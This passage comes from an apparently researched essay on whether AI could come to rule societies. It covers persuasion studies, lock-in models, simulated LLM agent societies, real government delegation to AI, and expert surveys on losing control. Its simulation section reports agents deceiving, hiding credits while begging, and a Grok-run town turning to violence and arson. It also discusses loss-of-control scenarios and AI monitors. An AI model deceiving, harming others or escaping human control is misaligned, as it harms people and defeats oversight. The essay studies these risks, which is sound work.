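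In the mathematical version, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements, which would eventually lead to the right answer if everyone worked alone. But the AI also pools everyone's estimates and reports the result back to them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where a weight of 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Everyone's estimate converges on the truth if

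(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ ≤ 1.

If the number of people multiplied by the two weights is above 1, the estimates almost certainly never reach the truth. Old evidence gains weight by this factor each time it passes from people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, so early mistakes count four times as much after every round trip and new measurements can't outweigh them. When Qiu and colleagues ran the model with a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong answer.

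With a hundred people, weights only slightly above 0.1 would cross this threshold, but an AI with millions of users would probably give each of them much less weight. If it averaged their opinions, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. The model also fits errors of fact better than errors of value, because it is unclear what would count as a fresh measurement on a moral question.

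The model assumes that nobody corrects for the double counting, but developers might be able to. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to give less weight to reports that merely repeat earlier ones. In a simulated three-round loop, this training reduced several measures of error by 65% to 91%.

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A hundred copies of a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from Reddit, on questions such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played an expert who summarised everyone's opinions for the group. On all four questions, the group ended up close to one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the agents received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how far to trust the expert. Because one model played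 every part, the result may also reflect that model's tendencies more than how people would behave.

Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. Variety fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, which is the clearer result. The researchers also tracked the heaviest users individually. All six measures of variety pointed to a loss after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

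Something else might have changed on the same dates, and the topics people raise with a chatbot don't directly show what they believe. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and want AI companies to run randomised experiments, which could separate the effect of a new model from the effects of other changes that week.

### Persuasion and how long it lasts

The loop can work only if chatbots change people's minds, and in single conversations they clearly do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The most persuasive model, a version of GPT-4o, moved opinions by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models persuaded people mostly by supplying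 many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

AI can also be more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues themselves and could win bonuses of up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. In another experiment, AI persuaded people to give an extra 21p of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, compared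 with 7p for professional fundraisers.

Chatbots can also shift people's moral views. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 moral dilemmas with one of two chatbots, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever produced the best consequences. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how far they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how far they favoured good consequences. The study had no group with a neutral chatbot. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect may be memory of their earlier answers.

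All these effects had weakened when the researchers contacted people again.

| What the conversation changed | Time until follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Support for moral rules | 2 weeks | About 59% |
| Support for the best consequences | 2 weeks | About 74% |
| Political opinions (2025 experiments) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Political opinions (2026 experiments) | 5 to 10 months | About 14% |
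| Donations to charity | 4.5 months | None detectable |

The experiments used different measures, so the rows can't be read as points on a single curve. In the longest follow-up, the effect of AI on political opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

A remaining shift of two points might still matter if people had such conversations every week and the shifts added up. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), the best test so far, gives little sign of that. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. After four weeks of normal use, some of them unknowingly received a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of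 this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point in a vote and barely distinguishable from no effect. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect over time. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The hidden campaign failed partly because 40% of its targets never received the message, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Even people who received it shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

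These experiments are good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly change a nation's politics through its chatbot. They are much weaker evidence about AI rule, because a government doesn't have to wait for people to raise a subject or worry about losing them to a competitor. It could argue its case openly in every school and news programme, which is closer to the kind of persuasion that worked. According to the theory of gradual disempowerment, AI would influence culture through such channels, and none of these experiments tested them.

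### Whether AI makes people's ideas more alike

AI could also reduce the range of ideas in a society without arguing for anything, if many people took suggestions from the same few models. Early experiments found this pattern in creative work. According to *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more similar to one another. Moon, Green and Kushlev found that essays by people added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as essays by GPT-4 did.

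Using AI can make people's ideas much more alike. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a reanalysis of an experiment in which people invented toys. Only 6% of the ideas produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of those produced without it. The review also covers a study of 52,000 online chess players, who improved after using AI to analyse their games but converged on similar opening moves.

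More recent work suggests that the loss of variety depends on how people use AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which people wrote metaphors. The metaphors became less varied as a group when AI supplied the ideas, but not when people supplied the ideas and AI only polished the wording. If the same holds in government, policy proposals would lose more variety when ministers ask AI for a list of policies than when they ask it to improve their own drafts.

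Mixing people with AI may also help preserve diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment by Shiiku and colleagues in which participants revised one another's stories. AI-only groups lost diversity, while groups of people and AI kept a better balance between creativity and diversity.

A different kind of narrowing could happen within one person over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models an assistant that learns a user's preferences and then keeps acting on them. Because the assistant fits those preferences so well, the user trusts it, relies on it more, and ends up held to preferences that might otherwise have changed. This is only a model, but it shows how an AI could preserve people's old values by continuing to do exactly what they once asked.

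The experiments on toy ideas, metaphors and chess openings support the claim that shared AI tools can make people's work more alike. They provide much less support for the claim that people's values would also converge, or would stay alike if the tools changed. People have little reason to defend an idea for a toy, but they may hold on to their religion or political party however many others use the same chatbot.

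### AI as a mediator

AI can also help people who disagree to understand one another. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers tested in 2024 on more than 5,000 people in Britain. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements of common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings to simulate an election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement, and the machine revises it.

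*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that people preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators about 56% of the time. Groups also became less divided after discussions that took about 15 minutes per question. In a repeat of the experiment with a representative sample of the British population, opinions again converged, but only on some topics. The revised statements gave minority views slightly more than proportional weight.

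Later tests of other ways to assist groups have had mixed results:

- *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups. Some of them first thought through the issue with a chatbot that didn't take sides. Their discussions were 0.31 standard deviations better in quality than those of people who did no such preparation, and 0.27 better than those of people who reflected alone.
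- In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three decided how to divide money among charities. They rated their satisfaction at 4.5 out of 5 whether or not an AI guided the discussion.
- *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 746 people helped set a budget for AI safety. They changed their views more when they took part in a discussion with AI agents than when an AI agent represented them. Representation by AI might save people time but deprive them of some of what they would have learned by taking part.

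Convergence counts as a success in these experiments but as a danger in the research on narrowing. The difference is partly in how people reach agreement. Members of a Habermas Machine group read a statement, objected to it and ranked the alternatives, so they could reject what the machine had written. Some critics still doubt that agreement should be the aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites Volpe's argument that a system built to produce consensus may undermine the free exchange of reasons that Habermas valued.

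The machine is an example of AI advice, the lowest degree of AI rule, because people kept the final say. A government could remove that safeguard by treating the predicted votes as if people had cast them. The machine might often predict correctly, but people would then have no independent way to point out its mistakes.

### Societies of language models

Researchers have also let language models govern one another. In GovSim, a simulation from 2024, several AI agents share a lake and must avoid catching so many fish that the stock collapses. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models prevented collapse, and that the others failed mostly because they did not predict the long-term effects of their catches. Even the best model prevented collapse in fewer than 54% of runs, according to *AgentCity* (2026).

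*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) repeated the test with eight newer models and let the agents write binding laws. Each game had five agents and lasted up to 12 rounds, with 40 games in each condition. When fish were plentiful, the community survived without starvation in 52.5% of games without laws and 75% of games with them, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake could not feed all five agents, laws made almost no difference, with rates of 0% without them and 2.5% with them.

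The agents often proposed laws that would have saved the rest by expelling a member, but they almost always voted them down. Their votes depended heavily on how the laws were presented. When a preview named the agent that a law would remove immediately, 8% voted for it, compared with 55% when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the law's full text did not close the gap. In another test, one sentence in the instructions could raise an agent's willingness to approve its own removal from 2.5% to 91%. If AI governments were this sensitive to wording, whoever worded the questions could have more power than the AI systems answering them.

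Longer simulations show how much the choice of model can matter. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. All five towns had the same rules and resources. The agents ran on AI companies' cheaper models, which newer models have since surpassed.

| Model running the agents | Survivors out of 10 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
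| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | No violence, theft or arson; 98% of votes in favour of proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Working government, but constant crime |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Violence and arson; all dead within four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Little crime, but no votes and no cooperation |
| All four together | 3 | Many votes, few agreements |

Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town. They say other runs turned out similarly, but they don't claim to have ranked the models. The peaceful Claude town also had the most confirmed deception, with 18 cases in which agents begged for credits while hiding credits they already had. Its near-unanimous votes might reflect good cooperation, or only the blind spots that copies of one model share.

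Agents also behaved differently depending on which models the other agents ran on. Agents running on Grok broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when grouped only with each other, but in 0.4% when grouped with agents running on other models. A safety test on a single model might therefore poorly predict how a government made up of several models would behave.

Much larger groups of agents can appear to build institutions very quickly. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined 27,269 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI. Within five days they were writing mostly about government and the economy, and some had started a religion. But they may only have been repeating patterns from human writing, and writing about government doesn't show that they could govern. None of these simulated societies governed humans, so they test whether AI agents can keep order among themselves, not how people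 would fare under AI rule.

### Why no experiment can test permanence

The longest follow-up in these experiments took place ten months after a conversation, and the simulated towns lasted 15 days. Even ten years of AI rule without a reversal would be consistent with a yearly reversal chance as high as 26%. Ethical experiments also have to let participants withdraw, so researchers could never test a government that its subjects cannot leave or remove.

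Persuasion faded while people were free to talk to friends, read other opinions and ignore the chatbot. It might fade more slowly, or not at all, under a regime that controlled those influences. Researchers may also find it harder to form a fair comparison group. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) questions whether there is still a population whose behaviour AI has not affected, and calls the long-run consequences of the feedback loop "genuinely unknown". The experiments can identify ways AI might change people's values and decisions, but they do not test AI rule and cannot measure how long it would last.

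## What governments and companies have already handed to AI

Governments and companies already rely on AI for some of their work, so researchers can study real delegation as well as experiments. No known case comes near sovereign authority. Most cases belong to the two lowest degrees of AI rule, in which AI gives advice or makes decisions that people can reverse. But a system can reach the third degree, in which nobody can overrule it in practice, even if its official role stays the same.

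### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet, in charge of public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Tirana Times reported that he promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" because an AI system could not take bribes, favour friends or give in to threats.

So far, Diella has mainly helped people use e-Albania, the state's website for public services, where it began as a chatbot in January 2025. JavaNews.al's *Më pak burokraci* (2026) reports the government's tally of more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 officially stamped documents issued with Diella's help, or about one document for every 19 interactions. Diella's avatar presented these figures in a video message in November 2026. A new version lets people describe what they need in ordinary language,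 then finds the right service and helps them complete the request.

The procurement role is still being defined. On 17 November 2026 Rama introduced a centralised purchasing system in which AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork. According to *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026), a report on the Albanian news site Albeu, Diella will also manage a virtual file on every business, so firms will no longer have to collect documents before they bid. A second assistant, Gjoni, will join it, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026). The tasks Rama described would help officials run a tender but do not include choosing the winner.

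Rama can also overrule Diella. The presidential decree that reappointed him as prime minister gave him direct responsibility for the AI minister. So far, Diella appears to give advice and carry out some routine tasks.

Routine tasks can still affect who wins a contract. If a firm's virtual file wrongly showed an unpaid tax bill, the firm might lose before any official compared the bids. Its owners would need a way to see the file, correct it and appeal. The government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, but IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) noted in August that the government had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

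The investigation in that headline concerns the National Agency for the Information Society, which built Diella. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, though as of August nobody had been indicted. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. The case is not evidence that the system is corrupt, but it shows the weakness in Rama's promise, since the people who write the software, choose its data and run it can be bribed even if the software cannot.

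Kayser-Bril had raised this worry in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, soon after the appointment. An official who personally steers contracts to friends risks being noticed. If nobody can audit the system, someone could alter its code or training data to favour the same bidders without leaving a trace, and only independent access to the system would rule this out.

Kayser-Bril also describes earlier AI politicians. A lawyer who stood for the British parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate won 99 votes out of about 36,000. A man who wanted AI to run Cheyenne, Wyoming, won 327 out of 11,500. In 2023, Romania introduced an "AI councillor" called Ion to summarise citizens' wishes for the government. Its public conversation with the prime minister turned out to be staged, and its website had stopped working by early 2025. These projects show that politicians like to announce AI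 colleagues, but they provide little evidence of how much authority AI has.

Albania also plans to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each. According to *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member legal implications ahead*, a commentary by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on what they missed, explain European Union law and suggest replies during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026. The assistants would only advise, but parliament is supposed to check the government. If a government agency ran them, it could influence both what members knew about a debate and what they said in it.

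### Drafting laws and delivering services

The United Arab Emirates has gone further towards using AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help write new laws and revise old ones using AI. The government planned to link federal and local laws to court judgments and data on public services, so the system could track a law's effects and suggest amendments. It expected AI to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. It later announced that a National AI System would be an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026.

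Ministers and the rulers of the emirates can still reject any draft, so formally the system only advises. Whether they would notice a bad draft depends partly on which stages get shorter. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to make a law from ten months to three. If research and drafting used to take eight months, the seven months saved could all come from those stages. If they took only four, at least three months would have to come from consultation and scrutiny. The government's announcements describe an ambition, so they are not evidence of how carefully officials check the drafts.

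Ordinary residents of the United Arab Emirates can't overrule the AI system used to draft laws, but they couldn't overrule the people who wrote the laws before it either. The country is a federation of monarchies, and its Federal National Council has only an advisory role in legislation. AI drafting has therefore taken little control from the public. The scale of AI rule measures only how power is divided between people and machines, so it doesn't show how fairly people share the power they still have.

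Ukraine has concentrated on public services. *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026), by the country's Ministry of Digital Transformation, describes an "agent-based state" in which AI takes over routine tasks and people receive services in seconds. Through a chat service called Diia.AI, Ukrainians can get advice and complete some applications from start to finish. The decisions delegated to AI here leave little room for judgement. An income certificate is either correct or not, and the applicant can usually tell. A mistake would be much harder to spot if the same agent decided which of two families needed housing more urgently.

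### AI companies

The most consequential delegation is probably happening inside AI companies, because the systems they build affect what everyone else can later delegate. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, according to the Anthropic Institute's report *When AI builds itself* (2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, as cited in the online publication The State of AI. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025.

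The figure counts code that Claude wrote and the company accepted. It does not measure what share of Anthropic's research Claude leads or what share of its engineers AI has replaced. If a researcher chose an experiment in one sentence and Claude wrote a thousand lines to run it, all of that code would count as Claude's, even though a person had decided what to investigate. The figure would also omit Claude's contribution if Claude proposed the experiment and a person wrote the code.

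Claude's share of a company's code can rise even if engineers write as much as before. If they still write 100 lines a day and Claude adds 400, its share is 80%, and there are 500 lines to check instead of 100. With the same number of reviewers and no better tools, each line would get a fifth of the attention. The company could still reject any of the code, so people can take back this delegation, but their approval would mean less than it used to.

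Finding out who leads the research would require following whole projects and recording who proposed each experiment, who interpreted the result, who decided what to try next, and how often people rejected the AI's proposals. A company could automate nearly all its coding while people still made all of those decisions. If AI already wrote almost all the code, the company could also hand those decisions to AI with little change in the share of code AI wrote.

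Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, has studied this transition under the name "AI handoff". Its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) defines handoff as "the process by which humans hand over significant decision-making power to AI systems". This is narrower than a handover of society's direction, since a company could let AI run its research while governments continued as before. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Apollo's November 2026 report on handoff at frontier companies warned of the risks and urged the government to find out quickly what was happening by having companies report how much of the relevant work they had automated.

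Such reports would help because outsiders can't see this kind of delegation. Albanians can use Diella and complain about it, but hardly anyone outside an AI company can tell whether a person or a model chose the company's latest line of research. Regular reports could reveal a trend early, while it would still be easy to reverse. They would need a better measure than lines of code, and someone independent would have to check them.

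People inside the companies have the authority to take decisions back but may feel unable to use it. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says it is easy to oppose handoff in principle, but that willingness to work with machines has for decades been the best predictor of an organisation's success. Teslo reports that some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they can't stop on their own. These are only insiders' impressions, but if they are accurate, competition could push a company towards the third degree of AI rule while its managers still had the legal right to intervene.

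Boaz Barak, another OpenAI researcher, thinks people should stay in control, with AI systems monitoring other AI systems on their behalf. According to Mowshowitz, Barak also thinks people will quickly lose control on the present path. His solution would still delegate a great deal to AI, since people would depend on the monitors' reports to know whether anything was wrong.

### Deferring to a chatbot

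People also delegate personal decisions to AI, which requires no institution's approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, looked for signs of this in about 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer service. Douglas and Duvenaud had also helped develop the theory of gradual disempowerment. The researchers analysed the conversations without reading individual users' messages.

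An AI model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user in three ways, on a scale from none to severe.

| Type | Example | Severe potential |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a user's theory that people are conspiring against them | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | Claude decides for the user whether a partner is a bad person | 1 in 2,100 |
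| Distorted actions | Claude writes a message to a partner, and the user sends it unchanged | 1 in 6,000 |

Milder potential was much more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and other personal matters. If no conversation fell into more than one category, about 1 in 700 would have severe potential of some kind. At that rate, a service with 10 million conversations a day would have about 14,000 with severe potential.

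Users often asked Claude for a verdict or a finished script and accepted it with little resistance. They also rated potentially disempowering conversations higher than other conversations. Ratings were lower than usual when users showed signs of having acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements, and some users wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated those conversations highly. This supports the worry that high approval would be poor evidence that an AI government was good.

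The study measured only the potential for harm. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote may have thought about it for an hour first, or may simply be bad at writing messages. The researchers couldn't follow users outside the conversation. They also had to rely on an AI model to classify something that people would often disagree about, although they checked its ratings against human ones. The sample came from one company's consumer product. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of person who used Claude or left ratings may also have changed.

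The study shows that people can give up judgement without any pressure from the AI, and be pleased with the result. The rates don't show that society is losing control, because deferring to an AI about a text message is very different from deferring to it about a constitution, and the user can stop at any time.

### Whether doctors lost skill

People can take back a decision they have handed to AI only if they can still make it competently. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, provides the best-known evidence that routine use of AI weakens professional skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen while the doctor works.

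The researchers compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and in the three months after, when they used AI on some days but not on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true fall could be small. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

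The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. The patients may also have differed in ways that the statistical adjustments missed. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, followed over the same six months, which would have shown how much of the fall had other causes.

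Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They may have grown used to a box on the screen that marked each growth and looked less carefully when it wasn't there. The difference affects how quickly people could take a task back from AI. Attention might return within days of switching the AI off, while a surgeon who had forgotten how to operate would have to retrain, and a profession that had stopped training surgeons would need many years to recover. Three months of data isn't enough to tell whether the doctors lost skill or only attention. The result fits Smith's worry about constant deference and Sahoo's about disuse, but it doesn't support any particular yearly rate of decline for whole institutions.

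### Three systems that governments withdrew

Several governments have taken decisions back from automated systems after serious harm. Two of the best-known systems used simple arithmetic, not AI in today's sense, but they show how people discover that a machine is making bad decisions and what they need to stop it.

In August 2020 England's exam regulator, Ofqual, graded pupils by algorithm because their exams were cancelled in the pandemic. Teachers estimated grades and ranked the pupils in each subject. For larger classes, the algorithm largely disregarded the estimates and assigned a range of grades based on the school's earlier results, so an outstanding pupil at a school with a poor record had little chance of the top grade. Pupils in very small classes, which were more common in private schools, kept their teachers' estimates. The algorithm lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that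 teachers had proposed.

Pupils noticed on the morning the results came out. They protested in the streets, their parents wrote to members of parliament, lawyers prepared to sue, and the Scottish government had already abandoned a similar system. Ministers gave way after four days and let pupils have their teachers' grades where these were higher. That could not fully undo the damage, because universities had already filled places and some students had to wait a year or go elsewhere. The share of A-level entries with one of the top two grades also rose from about 25% to about 38%, which made that year's results hard to compare with other years'.

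Australia took far longer to end Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began on a small scale in 2015 and expanded the next year, when a process that had once produced about 20,000 cases a year began producing that many a week. The scheme took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year and properly claimed benefits for the other half, when she earned nothing. The calculation treated her as earning A$500 every fortnight, so it looked as if the state had overpaid her. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips several years old.

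Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that this kind of averaging would be unlawful. Recipients began to publicise false debts within months of the expansion. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and because the tribunal did not publish such rulings, other recipients did not learn of them. The government conceded only in November 2019, after Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid organisation.

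Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully demanded about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people. It repaid about A$750 million, cancelled the remaining debts and later agreed to two compensation settlements, of A$112 million and A$475 million. A royal commission described the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism" and heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

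In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority from 2013 used a model that learned from data to select applications for checking. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and how officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the score. People made the final decisions, which were extremely harsh. A family could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often many thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

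In 2014 the authority stopped payments to about 300 families who used one childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, noticed a pattern in the cases and began to challenge them. The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws obtained internal information, and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding answers. Until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court accepted the rule that a family could lose its entire benefit over small mistakes, so even parents who appealed usually lost. A parliamentary inquiry found "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month, nearly seven years after the payments stopped.

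The prime minister, Mark Rutte, won the next election and formed another government. The state offered victims at least €30,000 each, but was still working through claims five years later. Families had lost jobs, homes and marriages. Courts had placed more than a thousand of their children in care, although how many placements the benefits affair caused is disputed.

England reversed its decision within days, while the Netherlands and Australia took years, probably mainly because English pupils could see that the mistake affected many of them. They all received their grades on the same morning, and many knew roughly what their teachers had expected. Each Dutch or Australian family received its own demand, and the state held the records showing how many others had the same problem. Many of the victims were also poor, and could not afford a lawyer or assumed the mistake was theirs.

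Legally, all three systems belonged to the second degree of AI rule, since ministers could have ended them at any time. But for a parent whose appeals failed, they were much closer to the third. The people who finally stopped them relied on a free press, courts, elections, and access to official records, all of which an AI government might remove. These systems also could not resist once ministers ordered a stop, but far more capable AI might be able to.

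## Surveys and forecasts

Researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters and the public how likely people are to lose control of AI. The answers are better evidence of what these groups believe than of what will happen, partly because small changes in a question can greatly change the answer.

### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers repeatedly since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The survey ran in autumn 2023, and 15% of the people contacted took part. Three groups each received a different question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

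| What the group had to estimate | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 5% | 16.2% |
| The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| The chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

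The second question covers only one way AI could cause the outcome, loss of control, so the answers to it should be no higher than the answers to the first. They were higher, as in 2022, perhaps because naming a specific cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Wording mattered even more elsewhere in the survey. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to do the same for every occupation only by 2116. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

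The 5% median is therefore a rough estimate. But the survey is good evidence that serious worry extended beyond a fringe, because between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave the outcome a probability of at least 10%.

In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objects that some survey questions told respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to outperform people at every task. The three questions in the table did not include that assumption. His other objection, that the survey asked how much to worry instead of carefully analysing the risks, is harder to answer.

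O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report on a larger survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers. It was conducted in the summer of 2024, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). Karanam, a member of the team, concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that researchers are not concerned about this threat. The two surveys are compatible despite their apparent difference, since someone can give extinction a 5% probability when asked and still worry more about other things. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

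Respondents to either survey may also know little about the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. Whether AI rule could last also depends partly on armies, laws and institutions, and people who build AI have no special expertise in these.

### More recent questions about losing control

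In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked national security experts directly about permanent loss of control. Its *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) was partly inspired by the physicist Arthur Compton, who in 1942 had to estimate the chance that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could calculate this from known physics, but nobody has comparable equations for political control.

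Thirty-three percent of the experts expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. On a separate question, 40% gave at least a 5% chance of a catastrophe killing at least 10 million people by 2050. The Institute for Security and Technology also found that 61% of those who answered both relevant questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable.

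Asking about control and deaths separately clearly improves on the AI Impacts wording. However, the totals don't show how many people expected humans to lose control without mass deaths, because everyone in the 33% might also be in the 40%. A yes to the question about control is also not necessarily a forecast of AI rule, since "beyond human control" could describe a single rogue program that copies itself across the internet while human governments carry on as before.

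*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. Its 272 experts assessed several risks, including the loss of human agency and autonomy. This category covers people who hand key decisions to AI, but also people who become mentally enfeebled or feel unable to shape their own lives, so a high rating wouldn't show that experts expected AI to govern. One participant gave a 10% probability of catastrophe if present policies continued and 5% if governments and companies took practical precautions. The participant didn't go lower because, in their view, cheap precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment or the lock-in of values.

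Results also depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the first AI Impacts question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, around ten times the figure for AI researchers. People who already worry about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers.

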